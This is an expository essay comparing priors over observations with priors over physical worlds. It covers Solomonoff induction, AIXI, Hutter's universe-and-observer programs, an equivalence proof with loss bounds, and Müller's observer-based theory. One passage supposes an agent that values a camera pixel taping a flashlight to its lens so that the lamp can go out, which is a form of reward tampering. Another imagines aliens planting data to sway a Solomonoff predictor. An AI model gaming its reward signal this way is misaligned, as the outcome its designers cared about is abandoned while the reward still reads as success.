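# Phenomenalist and physicalist priors: do they differ in prediction or only in valuation?

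## What are the two kinds of prior, and what would count as a difference between them?

A prior is the set of probabilities that a reasoner gives to its hypotheses before it has any evidence. Theorists who study ideal learners work with two kinds of prior, which differ in what the hypotheses are about. A phenomenalist prior assigns probabilities to streams of sensory input. A physicalist prior assigns them to whole physical worlds, and adds rules for locating the reasoner in a world and determining what it sees there. Since both kinds of prior can be used to predict what the reasoner will see, they may give the same predictions, and any remaining difference may concern only what the reasoner wants.

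To see how a prior works, suppose a reasoner knows that an urn holds either only black balls or black and white balls in equal numbers, and gives each hypothesis a prior of 1/2. It draws a black ball and puts it back. It then updates by Bayes' rule, multiplying each prior by the probability of drawing black under that hypothesis and rescaling the results to sum to one. The products are 1/2 × 1 for "all black" and 1/2 × 1/2 for the equal mix, so the probability of "all black" rises to 2/3. A second black ball raises it to 4/5.

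A reasoner's predictions depend on what it spreads its initial probabilities over. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, imagine 1,000 draws from an urn of unknown mix. A reasoner that claims to know nothing might treat every possible count of black balls as equally likely. Or it might treat every possible sequence of black and white as equally likely, in which case it expects a count near 500, because about 10^300 sequences contain exactly 500 black balls and only one contains 1,000. After ten black balls in a row, the first prior gives a probability of 11/12 that the next ball is black, while the second still gives 1/2 and always will, whatever is drawn.

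### Priors over observations

An observation sequence is the string of inputs that a reasoner receives over time, usually as bits. A one-pixel camera that records 1 for light and 0 for dark once a second might produce 1110001110. Hutter (2010), in *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)*, assumes that every observer's experience takes the form of a single binary string that grows with time, whether it comes from a robot's video file or a human optic nerve.

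To weigh such strings, theorists commonly measure simplicity by program length, the number of bits in a program that prints the string. A very short program can print "01" a million times, but a record of two million coin tosses almost certainly needs a program about as long as the record.

The Solomonoff prior, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964, turns program length into probability. Fix a universal computer, meaning one that can run any program. The weight of a string x is then

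M(x) = Σ 2^(−length(p)),

where the sum runs over every program p whose output begins with x, leaving out programs with superfluous bits at the end. If only two programs qualified, one of 10 bits and one of 12, M(x) would be 1/1024 + 1/4096, or about 0.0012. Rathmanner and Hutter offer a more intuitive reading: feed the computer coin tosses in place of a program, and M(x) is the chance that its output begins with x. To forecast, the reasoner divides. The probability that a 1 comes after x is M(x1)/M(x), and programs that printed anything other than x have already dropped out of the sum.

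Strictly, M is a semimeasure, which means the weights of a string's continuations may add up to less than the weight of the string. If M(x) is 0.10, M(x0) is 0.06 and M(x1) is 0.03, then the missing 0.01 belongs to programs that print x and then run forever without printing another bit. This missing weight matters to the dispute over whether a reasoner of this kind can expect to die.

A forecaster becomes an agent once it has a utility function, which gives each outcome a number for how much the agent wants it. For example, the function might assign one point for every second the pixel reads bright. The agent then picks the action with the highest expected utility, which is the average of the outcomes' numbers weighted by their probabilities.

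AIXI, an idealized agent defined by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, combines this decision rule with a Solomonoff-type prior. In each cycle, AIXI takes an action, and the environment returns an observation and a numerical reward. Its hypotheses are programs that take its actions as input and output observations and rewards, and it gives shorter programs more weight. It discards the programs that have mispredicted, then takes the first step of the plan with the highest expected total reward up to some horizon. No computer can run AIXI, but it serves as a standard of comparison. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of the problems facing agents that are part of their environments, treats AIXI as a good model of an agent that is outside its environment, like someone playing a video game.

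AIXI's prior is phenomenalist because it is a distribution over inputs, given actions. One of its programs may simulate a galaxy while computing the next bit. The simulation doesn't affect the program's weight, which depends only on its length, or whether the program is ruled out, which depends only on the bits it prints.

### Priors over worlds

A simple example is a room with a lamp on a timer, two cameras, and a closed box with a die inside. A program computes the state of everything in the room, second by second. The program alone doesn't predict what a reasoner will see, because it doesn't specify which camera is the reasoner's. A locating map adds this information. For example, it might find the camera on the north wall, read one of its pixels once a second, and write 1 if the brightness is above a threshold and 0 if not. Applying the map to the other camera, which faces the door, gives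 a different string from the same room. Turning the die from a two to a five changes neither string.

In Hutter's formal version, a program q generates a universe, and a second program s takes that universe as input and extracts what one observer records. To do this, s has to contain the observer's position, orientation and powers of perception. The simplest kind of physicalist prior gives each pair (q, s) a weight of 2^−(length(q) + length(s)). The induced prior is the resulting distribution over observation sequences, which gives each sequence x the total weight of all pairs whose output begins with x.

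Hutter uses the two lengths to choose a single theory, the shortest pair that reproduces an observer's past, and his reason for counting s applies to physicalist priors generally. A very short program can print the whole numbers in binary one after another (1, 10, 11, 100 and so on), and the resulting string contains every finite pattern, including a complete record of the visible universe. If only the length of q counted, this program would be an excellent theory of everything, even though it predicts nothing until someone specifies where in the string to look, which takes as many bits as writing out the universe. For ordinary physics, specifying the observer's location takes few bits. Hutter estimates that it takes about 75 bits to pick out the Sun among all the stars that have ever existed, 3 more for the Earth among the planets and 33 for one person among seven billion. This sum leaves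 out perception, and a full locating map must also turn the state of a brain or a circuit into a string of bits.

Some authors call the locating map a bridge rule, or a bridge hypothesis when the reasoner is unsure of it. Rob Bensinger uses these terms in *Building Phenomenological Bridges* (2013) and illustrates them with an imaginary agent called Cai. Cai models its world as a three-by-three grid of tiles that change among white, gray and black by fixed laws. Cai is the center tile. It sees its four neighbors as patches of cyan, magenta and yellow, and never sees the corner tiles.

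Bensinger gives Cai two hypotheses that fit the same run of colors. In the first, each shade always produces the same color, but the laws of the grid are full of exceptions. In the second, the grid has a single law, that adjacent gray and white tiles swap, but a gray tile to the north looks black to Cai. The second hypothesis has simpler physics and a more complicated bridge. The two disagree about the present state of a corner Cai cannot see, and about the colors Cai will see later. So a physicalist reasoner needs a prior over locating maps as well as over worlds. Bensinger shows that with no penalty on complicated bridges, the universe could be a single apricot whose atoms are each tied to some elaborate experience. If only the simplest bridges are allowed, the world ends up as a collection of objects shaped just like the reasoner's mental states.

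In philosophy, phenomenalism is roughly the doctrine that statements about material things reduce to statements about experience, and physicalism is the doctrine that everything is physical. Here "phenomenalist" and "physicalist" describe only the kind of thing that a reasoner's hypotheses are about, which need not match the reasoner's philosophical doctrine. Hutter, for example, writes his hypotheses as programs for universes, yet he regards the bit string as the only observation and everything built on it as "imagination". Bensinger likewise allows that one may treat Cai's grid as a bookkeeping device for assigning numbers to images. *Law without law* (2017), by contrast, makes a claim about reality. It postulates that the observer's state alone, with no world or physical laws behind it, determines the chances of what that observer sees next. A reasoner can adopt the Solomonoff prior without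 accepting that postulate.

### Where the question came from

The dispute grew out of a problem that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky described on Facebook and Bensinger then wrote up in a series of posts on the forum LessWrong in 2013 and 2014. The problem, which they called naturalized induction, is how to build a reasoner that can treat its own computations as processes in the world. *The Problem with AIXI*, from March 2014, calls Solomonoff reasoners Cartesian, after Descartes' division of mind from matter. Such a reasoner treats the world as "a sort of qualia factory", a machine for delivering experiences to it across a barrier that only sensory and action bits can cross. Bensinger argued that this causes several practical problems, including that AIXI cannot foresee its own death.

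In *Can We Do Without Bridge Hypotheses?*, Bensinger (2014) considered whether a reasoner needs bridge hypotheses at all. His earlier post had already rejected building in a single bridge rule that the machine could not revise. Fixing the rule would not remove the designers' own uncertainty about how the machine's perceptions arise from its hardware.

In a comment on *The Problem with AIXI*, a reader objected that if naturalized induction is a computer program, then it is in AIXI's hypothesis space by definition. The equivalence claim grows out of this objection. The objection is a good one, but it shows only that some program in that space prints whatever a given computable world and locating map would yield. It leaves open how much weight that program carries, and whether an agent that wants reward would use the forecast in the same way as an agent that wants something in the world.

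In 2021 Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel tried to replace the Cartesian framework with a theory they named infra-Bayesian physicalism, in which the agent's losses depend on which computations the universe runs. On the AIXI side, Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, tried to state AIXI's alleged failures precisely and prove that they occur. They worked mainly with a variant of AIXI that predicts its own actions as well as its inputs.

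### Four things that "differ" can mean

Much of the argument over these priors runs together four separate questions, and the room with the lamp helps to pull them apart.

Two reasoners with the same history may give different probabilities to the next observation. For example, one may think there is a 0.9 probability that the pixel will read bright a second from now, and the other 0.6. This is the plainest kind of difference in prediction, and the only kind the reasoners could settle by waiting to see what they observe.

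The two priors may also differ over facts that will never be observed, such as the number on the die. A physicalist prior gives a probability that the die shows six, found by adding up the weights of the worlds where it does. A distribution over strings of bits contains no such event. *Solomonoff's solipsism*, a LessWrong exchange, includes a disagreement about whether that settles the matter. One contributor held that any larger reality is an add-on, absent from Solomonoff's own scheme. Another replied that a hypothesis can be any computable model that predicts the inputs, including the laws of a universe together with the observer's location in it, and that one can query such a model about the rest of its universe. Each is right about a different object, since M itself covers only strings while the programs behind M can describe dice. Either way, observation doesn't help, because hypotheses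 that differ only about what is inside the box predict the same inputs, so their relative odds never change from those in the prior.

Two agents can agree on every probability and still differ in their utilities, as when one wants the pixel bright and the other wants the lamp on. AIXI is like the first agent because its rewards arrive through its input channel. That is a design choice, and a commenter on *The Problem with AIXI* recommended defining utility over the agent's model of the world instead. An agent with that kind of utility function needs hypotheses that include lamps.

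Finally, the two agents may differ in their actions. Given a flashlight and some tape, the agent that values the pixel can tape the flashlight to the lens and let the lamp go out. Without the flashlight, both agents may keep the lamp on. An outsider can see actions, but they depend on both probabilities and utilities. An agent that refuses every bet on a six may think a six is unlikely, or may not care what happens in worlds where the die lands on six.

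According to the equivalence thesis, for any reasonable physicalist prior there is a phenomenalist prior that gives effectively the same probabilities to future observations, and vice versa. Two reasoners with such matching priors need differ only in what they value, and therefore in what they do. The opposing view is that in at least one situation an agent could face, switching from one kind of prior to the other changes what the agent should expect to observe, whatever the agent values.

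## Does a prior over worlds yield an equivalent prior over observations?

A physicalist reasoner can always turn its prior into a forecast of what it will see. For each possible world, it multiplies the probability of the world by the probability of seeing a given sequence there, and then it adds up the results. For worlds with chance events in them, Hutter writes this as

P(o) = Σ S(o|u) Q(u),

where Q(u) is the probability of universe u, S(o|u) is the probability of observing o in that universe, and the sum runs over all universes. The resulting P is a distribution over observation sequences, so a phenomenalist could adopt it as a prior.

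Suppose there are two possible worlds. World 1 has a probability of 2/3 and contains one observer, who sees a red light twice. World 2 has a probability of 1/3 and contains two observers, one who sees red twice and one who sees red and then green. The physicalist doesn't know which world it is in or, if it is in World 2, which observer it is. It divides World 2's probability evenly between the two observers.

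| World | Observer | Probability | Sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | the only one | 2/3 | red, red |
| 2 | the first | 1/6 | red, red |
| 2 | the second | 1/6 | red, green |

Everyone sees red first, so the first light rules nothing out, and the physicalist gives green a probability of 1/6. A phenomenalist who has never heard of either world could start with a probability of 5/6 on "red, red" and 1/6 on "red, green". After the first red light, this reasoner also gives green a probability of 1/6.

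After a second red light, the physicalist can also assign a probability to being in World 1, which is 2/3 divided by 5/6, or 4/5. The phenomenalist's prior does not include being in World 1 as an event. The even split between observers is part of the physicalist's prior. Other ways of weighting observers give different forecasts, but a phenomenalist can also match any of those.

Such copying is always possible, so it doesn't prove much. Someone had to use the worlds to calculate 5/6 and 1/6. A harder question is whether a phenomenalist who never considers worlds, and weighs sequences only by the lengths of the programs that print them, would make the same forecasts.

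With many ordinary priors, a finer description of the world changes the forecast. Hutter (2006) gives an example with colored objects in *On the Foundations of Universal Sequence Prediction*. Suppose two reasoners both claim to know nothing about an urn of balls. The first sorts the balls into black and not black and treats every proportion of black as equally likely, so it gives the first ball a 1/2 probability of being black. The second sorts them into black, white and colored and treats every mix of the three as equally likely, so it gives a probability of 1/3.

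Priors based on program length are much less sensitive to this. In the same paper, Hutter gives each hypothesis a weight of 2^(−L), where L is the length of the shortest program that specifies it. He then groups the hypotheses that a simple computable rule sends to the same result and adds up their weights. Each total matches the weight that the result would have received directly, to within a constant factor. If the hypotheses are worlds and the results are observation sequences, this is close to an equivalence between the two kinds of prior. However, it assumes a single fixed rule from worlds to observations, and a physicalist is usually unsure about that rule.

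### Hutter's complete theory of everything

Theorists had put priors on entire universes before. In *Algorithmic Theories of Everything*, Schmidhuber asks which universe a particular observer is in. He discards every universe that doesn't contain this observer and scales up the prior probabilities of the rest. This gives a probability for each universe, but it isn't enough to predict what the observer will see next, because it leaves out where in the universe the observer is and what it can perceive.

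Hutter adds the missing part, an observer program s, and calls the pair of s and the universe program q a complete theory of everything. When s needs a bit of the universe that q has not yet written, q runs until it writes that bit. The shortest pair that fits the observer's past observations then predicts the later ones.

Because only the combined length counts, a theory can shorten one program by lengthening the other. Hutter takes the astronomical tables available in 1600 as an example. In an Earth-centered model, q describes the planets' motions more or less as people see them, so s does little. A Sun-centered model has a simpler q, but its s must convert the planets' positions into what an astronomer on Earth would see. If both models fit the tables perfectly, the Sun-centered one is better only if it saves more bits in q than it adds in s.

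Specifying an observer's location takes far fewer bits than specifying modern physics itself. Hutter guesses that a program for the standard model of particle physics plus gravity would take about 20,000 characters, or perhaps a tenth of that if written as compactly as possible. His estimates for locating one person add up to 111 bits, or about 14 characters.

These bit counts can also be read as probabilities. Using 33 bits to specify a person gives that person a probability of one in 2^33, or about one in 8.6 billion, which is roughly the same as choosing evenly among seven billion people. In the two-world example, specifying one of World 2's two observers takes one bit, so each observer gets half of that world's weight.

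The same reading explains why the string of all whole numbers can't be used to predict anything. Locating a record that continues with a 1 in the string takes as much information as locating one that continues with a 0, so the theory makes neither continuation more probable.

Hutter's rule keeps only the shortest pair, and this carries a risk. He points out that among the longer programs that fit the past, nearly as many lead to totally different predictions as agree with the shortest one. A forecast based on one program can therefore go wrong, though he thinks this seldom happens in practice. He suggests keeping every theory that fits and weighting each by its length. Applied to pairs, this gives the induced prior

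I(x) = Σ 2^−(Length(q) + Length(s)),

where the sum runs over all pairs whose observations begin with x.

Two conventions make this sum well defined. Each s must mark its own end, so that a computer reading s followed by q can separate the two. The sum also leaves out any bits of q that are not needed to produce x, as in the Solomonoff prior M.

The second convention allows q to keep reading new bits while the universe runs, and those bits can serve as chance events. A fair coin toss inside the world then uses one bit, which halves the weight of the pair. Hutter's treatment of chance has the same effect, because he adds the number of bits needed to record the outcomes of chance events to the lengths of the two programs. He illustrates this with the binary digits of π, which look like coin tosses. The hypothesis that they are coin tosses takes a very short program but needs one more bit for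 every digit. A program that computes π is longer but needs no extra bits, so its total length is shorter once there are enough digits.

### The proof in both directions

One prior dominates another if it gives every sequence at least a fixed positive fraction of the weight the other gives it. The equivalence claim is that M and I dominate each other.

M dominates I. The proof uses a program r that reads s and q, runs them in turns as Hutter describes, and prints the observations. Joining r, s and q end to end gives a single program that prints what the pair would have printed. Suppose r is 50 bits long. A pair with 400 bits in q and 100 in s then becomes a program of 550 bits, with weight 2^−550 instead of 2^−500. The factor of 2^−50 is the same for every pair because r never changes. For a given x, none of the combined programs is the beginning of another, so we can add their weights without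 counting anything twice. M(x) includes these weights and those of any other programs that print x, so M(x) is at least 2^−50 times I(x).

For the other direction, any program p whose output begins with x can be treated as a universe whose entire history is that output. We can pair p with a locating map that copies that history bit by bit. If the map is 10 bits long, the pair has 2^−10 times the weight that p has in M. There is one such pair for every program in M's sum, so I(x) is at least 2^−10 times M(x).

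The worlds in this second half are odd because they contain only one observer's stream of experience. A physicalist with this prior gives some probability to living in such a world, which is enough to keep its forecasts close to the phenomenalist's.

This half of the proof also depends on letting q read new bits as it runs. If every q had to be complete before its universe began, each pair of programs would produce one fixed sequence, so there could be no more sequences than pairs. Almost every infinite sequence of fair coin tosses would be missing. Because M gives non-negligible weight to the hypothesis of fair coin tosses, I could not stay within a constant factor of M.

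Other authors have proved closely related results. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (Young 2026) gives the general form of the first half. If a universal computer can imitate another machine after reading some prefix, its prior is at least the other machine's prior multiplied by two to the power of minus the prefix's length. *Applications of Algorithmic Probability to the Philosophy of Mind* (Leuenberger 2017) proves both halves for a slightly different case, in which one program of a pair prints a sequence of mental states and the other prints the number of a place in that sequence. The total weight of the pairs that pick out a given mental state is within constant factors of the weight of the single programs that print that state.

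It follows from the proof that the induced prior is itself a Solomonoff prior, calculated on a different computer from M, so switching from this phenomenalist prior to this physicalist one is like switching programming languages. The different computer takes s and then q as its input and prints the resulting observations. If coin tosses determine the input, the chance that the output begins with x is exactly I(x). The computer is universal because it can run any program when s is the copying map.

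Anyone who uses a Solomonoff prior already has to choose a language. As *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) explains, different universal computers give different priors and different predictions, although the predictions converge as data accumulate. A reasoner who can't decide can combine the priors, since Young proves that a weighted mixture of all the Solomonoff priors is itself a Solomonoff prior.

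### What a constant factor means for predictions

Two priors can be equivalent even if they differ by a factor as enormous as 2^50, because the factor applies to the weight of a whole sequence, however long. It therefore limits the combined difference across all the forecasts the two reasoners ever make.

Log loss, a standard way to score forecasts, makes this exact. A reasoner that gave probability 1/2 to what happened loses one bit, one that gave 1/4 loses two bits, and one that was certain and right loses nothing. The product of M's step-by-step forecasts for a sequence x is M(x), apart from any weight missing at the very start, so M's total loss is the base-two logarithm of 1/M(x). With the illustrative lengths above, M's total loss on any sequence, however long, is at most 50 bits more than that of I, and the total loss of I is at most 10 bits more than M's. Sterkenburg's *Solomonoff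 Induction* (2026) proves the general version: for each predictor in a mixture, the mixture's total loss exceeds that predictor's by at most a constant, whatever the sequence.

An older result compares each reasoner with the truth. *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* traces it to Solomonoff, who published it 14 years after first proposing his prior. Suppose that the observations really do come from some computable probability distribution. At each step, take the difference between the Solomonoff forecast and the true probability, and square it. The expected total of these squares, over all time, is at most about 0.69 times the length in bits of the shortest program for the true distribution. (The 0.69 is the natural logarithm of 2, and for M there is also a constant to add.)

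For a source that takes 100 bits to specify, this comes to about 69. An error of more than 0.1 adds at least 0.01 to the total, so an endless series of forecasts contains, on average, at most about 6,900 such errors.

When the sequence is fully determined, the proof takes only a few lines, and Hutter gives it in the 2006 paper:

1. Suppose that a 100-bit program prints the true sequence. Then M gives every initial stretch of the sequence a weight of at least 2^−100, because that program never drops out of the sum.
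2. At each step, M gives the correct next bit some probability m. The shortfall is 1 − m, and 1 − m is never more than −ln m.
3. Adding up −ln m over all the steps so far gives −ln of the weight of the whole stretch, which is at most 100 × ln 2, or about 69.
4. So the shortfalls add up to no more than 69, however long the sequence goes on. An endless series of positive numbers can have a finite sum only if the numbers shrink toward zero, which means that M's probability for the correct bit approaches 1.

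For the physicalist, only the first step changes. The induced prior gives each initial stretch a weight of at least 2^−110 (100 bits for the program and 10 for the copying map), so the limit rises from 69 to 76. In general, switching priors adds only a constant to the limit. Both reasoners' predictions approach the true probabilities, and therefore each other. How much they can disagree along the way depends on the size of the constants.

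### Assumptions behind the proof

The second half of the proof treats every program as a possible world, including one that prints only a single observer's sensations. Many physicalists would reject this, and might insist, for example, that a world has three dimensions of space and obeys local laws. The proof can still work under that restriction, because such a world may contain a computer running the program p, with a locating map that reads the computer's output. If a fixed number of bits is enough to specify the world and the map, the proof holds with a larger constant.

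Hutter describes an extreme case, a single universe that runs every program a little at a time. Any complete theory with programs q and s can be restated in this universe by using a longer map that first picks out the output of q and then applies s. This makes the theory only a constant number of bits longer. The variety that the proof requires can therefore come from the maps instead of the worlds.

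If a physicalist restricts both, M still dominates the induced prior, so the phenomenalist's loss exceeds the physicalist's by at most a constant. But the physicalist may assign probability zero to something that then happens, so there is no limit on how much more it can lose than the phenomenalist. Standish (2018), in *Why Occam's Razor*, shows how much the induced prior depends on the map. He treats all infinite strings as equally likely descriptions of worlds, and a single observer as a computable rule that reads some of the bits and gives them a meaning. The prior probability of a meaning depends on how many bits the observer has to read to arrive at it. This gives a Solomonoff prior when the observer is a universal computer, but an observer with a more limited rule need not have one.

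The first half of the proof requires locating maps to be computable, since otherwise no program could serve as s. Hutter considers it obvious that observation is computable if the universe is. A physicalist could still propose a map that depends on facts no program can compute, such as which programs eventually halt, and the proof doesn't cover a prior that uses such a map.

Hutter (2006) shows that M does almost as well as any competing prior that is a computable mixture of hypotheses, even if the true world is uncomputable. The constant in this case is about 0.69 times the length of the shortest program that specifies the mixture.

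Each map must also pick out one observer and give one string. If a map alternated bits from the records of both observers in World 2, neither observer could tell from it what to expect. Hutter uses a string that records the signals from the sensory nerves. Leuenberger objects that damage to the visual cortex changes what a person experiences while the signals from the eyes stay the same, so he uses the state of the whole brain. The proof works for either choice, provided that both reasoners predict the same string.

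Finally, the error bound assumes that there is always a next observation. Hutter limits his formal definition to universe programs with infinite output, and if an observer's lifetime is finite, he pads its string with zeros. Observations that stop are a separate problem, which bears on whether an agent can expect to die.

### Single forecasts

The bounds in the proof apply to totals and guarantee very little about any single forecast. Suppose that after some history, the physicalist assigns probability 1/2 to a flash of light in the next second. M's weight for the history followed by the flash is at least 2^−50 times I's, and its weight for the history alone is at most 2^10 times I's. Dividing the first bound by the second shows that the phenomenalist's probability for the flash is at least 2^−60 times the physicalist's, so the bounds allow it to be as low as 2^−61, or about 4 × 10^−19.

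Solomonoff's bound doesn't rule this out either. If the true probability is 1/2, a forecast close to zero adds only about 0.25 to a total that may go as high as 69. The total is also an average over everything that might have happened, so errors in forecasts made after a one-in-a-million event count for only a millionth of their size. Two reasoners could therefore disagree strongly about what follows a very unusual event, and this would barely affect the total.

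The sum includes only forecasts for observations the reasoner makes. An agent choosing between two doors needs to predict what is behind each one, but it opens only one, so the sum omits its forecast for the other.

Sterkenburg notes that for any two Solomonoff priors defined on different computers, there are sequences on which their forecasts never converge. If the observations come from a computable distribution, the probability of getting such a sequence is zero. But the bound on log loss applies to these sequences too, so two reasoners' total losses can stay within a constant of each other even if their predictions never converge.

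## Can a prior over observations alone recover a shared physical world?

The equivalence proof doesn't show that a reasoner who starts from observations will end up with anything like physics, because it lets a bare stream of sensations count as a world. In 2011 the AI researcher Paul Christiano argued that such a reasoner would, because the shortest description of a person's experience specifies a lawful universe and the person's location in it.

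### A universe and a pointer

Christiano's universe and pointer correspond to Hutter's programs q and s. The pointer has to include the outcome of any chance event the person has observed, such as a coin landing heads. Christiano used the lengths of these descriptions to weight experiences, following Wei Dai's proposal UDASSA.

Physics can shorten a description because a program needs to contain the laws only once, however many observations they help to predict. Hutter guesses that the known laws take 20,000 characters, or about 160,000 bits. A camera that records one bit per second produces that many in less than two days. If the laws save even a small fraction of the bits in a long and varied record, the total saving eventually exceeds the length of the laws.

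A prior over observations alone does not recover a physical world when the observations are too simple. If a one-pixel camera sees only a lamp on a timer, its output is a string that repeats a fixed cycle, and the shortest program for that string just prints the cycle, without modeling a lamp or a room. Christiano's claim is plausible only for observers who see many different things that the same laws explain.

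Matolcsi (2026), in *Probabilities are not the right concept*, defends a similar claim and sketches a possible pointer. A program could define temperature, distance and time, find the coldest spot in the history of the universe (which, as far as he recalls, humans created), and give a person's position in years and kilometers from that spot.

A commenter on the post doubted that the best program would look like this, because there are an enormous number of programs, some of them very clever. Suppose a person stores everything they have seen on a hard drive and sends it through a portal to a Solomonoff reasoner in another universe. A program that finds the hard drive, copies its contents and then prints zeros fits the past as perfectly as one that goes on predicting what the person sees, and it may be shorter.

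The two also argued about deliberate interference. Aliens in another universe might want to influence someone who is about to make an important decision using a Solomonoff predictor. They could put copies of that person's observations where short programs would find them, and then choose how the copies continue. Matolcsi thinks this is a problem for the Solomonoff prior, but he replied that the shortest program would still consist of a universe and a pointer, in this case to the aliens' computer, where a simulation of the person is running. The commenter answered that the pointer might not lead to the person. If the aliens display the predicted observations on giant antimatter statues, the shortest program may point to the statues, which don't contain the person.

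This disagreement is partly about what the claim means. Read broadly, it is trivially true, because any program can count as a universe with a pointer that copies its output. If the universe must have our own physics and the pointer must pick out the person's eyes, the claim is a guess about program lengths. No general method exists for finding the shortest program, and the commenter admitted having no better program to offer.

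The commenter argued that a full simulation of our universe takes more bits to specify than a person's raw observations, because the simulation has to include the initial conditions and the results of all the quantum events that could have affected that person so far.

That would be a serious problem if only the shortest program counted, but M adds up the weights of all the programs that fit the observations. Suppose the laws and the pointer take 1,000 bits, and the universe contains a million fair coin tosses, of which only ten affect what the person sees. A program that lists every outcome is 1,001,000 bits long. But 2^999,990 such programs give the same observations, and their combined weight is 2^−1,010, equal to that of one program that lists only the ten relevant outcomes. A lawful universe can therefore account for most of a forecast even if every full simulation of it is very long.

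The equivalence proof still holds as long as the physicalist's locating maps may also point to hard drives and statues. A physicalist who allowed only maps that lead to a sense organ or a brain would expect more sights at the moment when the phenomenalist, relying on the hard-drive program, expected zeros. The disagreement would soon end, because the hard-drive program drops out of the sum once the person sees something that isn't coded as a zero.

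### Müller's postulate

In *Law without law*, the physicist Markus Müller reverses the usual order of explanation by starting with observers and trying to derive the appearance of a world. He represents an observer at a given moment by a finite string of bits, called the observer state, which encodes the observer's current observations and everything in its memory, conscious or not. A complete readout of a brain would be an example.

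An observer in state x moves next to either x0 or x1. Müller postulates that the chance of each is the Solomonoff forecast for the added bit given x. These are objective chances, not anyone's beliefs. An insect crawling over the edge of a table has a high chance of experiencing a fall, even if it is too simple to believe anything.

Müller adjusts the Solomonoff prior, M, in two ways. First, he rescales it so that the probabilities of the two possible next bits always add up to one. Without rescaling they add up to less, because M gives some weight to sequences that stop. Second, different universal computers give different priors, so he counts something as a prediction of the theory only if all of these priors agree on it. The theory therefore gives no definite probability for the next bit, and its predictions are mostly about the long run.

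Since the string only grows, each state contains a full record of all earlier states. Müller (2025), in *Algorithmic idealism*, calls this unrealistic for human observers and is working on a version that allows forgetting.

### How an external world emerges

Müller begins with simple regularities, expressed as yes-or-no questions about the observer state. A program must always be able to answer the question, and the answer must be able to stay yes indefinitely. One example is whether at least 90 percent of the bits are ones. If the answer has been yes at every step so far, the chance of another yes approaches 1 as the run gets longer. The chances of an exception at each step, over all steps, add up to at most roughly the number of bits needed to specify the question.

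This helps with the philosopher Nelson Goodman's puzzle about induction. Suppose the newest bit has been 1 at every step up to step N. The rules "always 1" and "1 up to step N, then 0" both fit everything the observer has seen. Müller's result applies to both, but if N is a large number with no simple description, the second rule takes many more bits to specify. He therefore expects the simpler rule to become reliable much sooner.

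Müller's main theorem concerns entire laws. A law here is a computable probability measure μ, meaning that a program can calculate the probability of every next bit to any desired accuracy, and the probabilities of the two possible next bits always add up to one. He proves that, with probability at least 2^−K(μ), the observer's actual chances converge to the probabilities given by μ, where K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program for μ.

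The proof takes two steps:

1. If the bits came from μ, then with probability one they would form a sequence on which M's forecasts converge to μ's. This is the standard result about Solomonoff prediction.
2. M gives every string at least 2^−K(μ) times the weight that μ gives it. The same holds for sets of infinite sequences, so the sequences on which the forecasts converge have a total chance of at least 2^−K(μ).

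Müller calls this "inverse Solomonoff induction." In ordinary Solomonoff induction, a law produces the bits and the forecasts converge to that law. In his theory, the forecasts themselves determine the probabilities of the bits, and these probabilities may converge to a law.

The guarantee is weak for any particular law. The minimum probability is about one in a thousand for a law with a 10-bit program, and about 8 × 10^−31 for one with a 100-bit program. Müller also does not know whether the observer's chances must converge to any computable law. He assumes that they do for the rest of the paper, and suggests that a weaker kind of lawfulness may hold in every case. In *Algorithmic Idealism* (2026), an updated version of his later paper, he calls the existence of a lawful external world "a prediction" of the theory. He has proved only that every computable law has some chance of emerging,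 and that the guaranteed minimum is higher for simpler laws.

To get from a law to a world, Müller looks at how a computer would run the program for μ. The computer reads random bits, changes its working memory, and occasionally adds a bit to the observer's record. The memory can hold much more than the record, and its contents help explain which bits come next. Müller defines a "computational ontological model" as a computable process of this kind, together with a computable function that reads the observer's state from the state of the process. This is a world with a locating map. If a simple law emerges, at least one simple model of this kind exists, and the observer can treat it as the external world. Müller notes that the observer's place in the world must be simple too, because the program for μ has to specify both. The world and its map are very close to Christiano's universe and pointer.

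Müller also expects this world to start simple and look more complex over time, since computations with short programs tend to behave that way. He compares the starting state to the Big Bang. He doesn't derive any particular laws, such as general relativity.

The emergent world isn't unique. A Turing machine with a one-dimensional tape and a universe with three dimensions of space can give the same probabilities for every observation, and Müller regards the choice between them as a matter of usefulness. The world may also be very sparse, because the theorem doesn't guarantee that it will contain objects or other observers. Fair coin tossing, for example, is one of the simplest laws, and an observer whose chances converge to it needs no world beyond a coin.

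An observer in a richer world can reason about it in the ordinary way. According to *Mind before matter* (2018), an earlier essay by Müller, the emergent world can causally explain the observer's states, including through evolution, even though it isn't fundamental. Someone who adopts this view still has good reason to avoid a falling brick.

### Abby, Bambi and the sunrise

A world that emerges from one observer's states might not be shared with anyone else. Müller's *From observers to physics via algorithmic information theory* illustrates the problem with two observers, Abby and Bambi (Alice and Bob in *Law without law*). The probabilities of Abby's next states have come to follow a simple law, so she appears to live in an external world. There she meets Bambi, whose brain also contains information that changes over time.

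Abby is almost certain that the sun will rise tomorrow and that she will see Bambi watching it. Her world assigns a probability to each way the information in Bambi's brain might develop, with a probability near 1 for the sunrise. But under Müller's postulate, the probability of what Bambi herself will see depends only on her own state and is given by the Solomonoff forecast. The postulate does not guarantee that the two probabilities are equal. If they differ, Abby may watch Bambi enjoy the sunrise while the Bambi she knew most likely goes on to experience something else.

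Müller proves that the two probabilities converge under three conditions. Abby's chances must have settled into a computable law, with some computable process serving as her world. A computable function must read Bambi's state from that world. Bambi's record must either stay the same or gain one bit at each step, and it must grow without bound. Then, with probability one in Abby's world, the difference between the two probabilities shrinks to zero as Bambi's record gets longer. The proof uses the convergence theorem again, because Abby's world and the function that reads Bambi's state together give a computable law for Bambi's record.

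The probabilities can differ greatly if Bambi's state is too simple, which roughly means that she is too young. Her state is too simple if its shortest description takes far fewer bits than specifying the laws of Abby's world and Bambi's place in it. Suppose her state takes 1,000 bits and the world takes 16,000, roughly Hutter's most compact estimate for physics. A program that prints Bambi's state and then continues in some arbitrary but simple way needs only slightly more than 1,000 bits. It has roughly 2^15,000 times the weight of the program for Abby's world, so Bambi's probabilities need not match that world's at all. Müller gives an intuitive argument for this condition but no formal proof.

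He first called such an observer a "probabilistic zombie" and later a "probabilistic changeling," after the infants in folklore that demons swapped for human children. The new name avoids implying that the observer has no first-person perspective. The Bambi in Abby's world does have one, but it is a very unlikely continuation of the earlier Bambi's.

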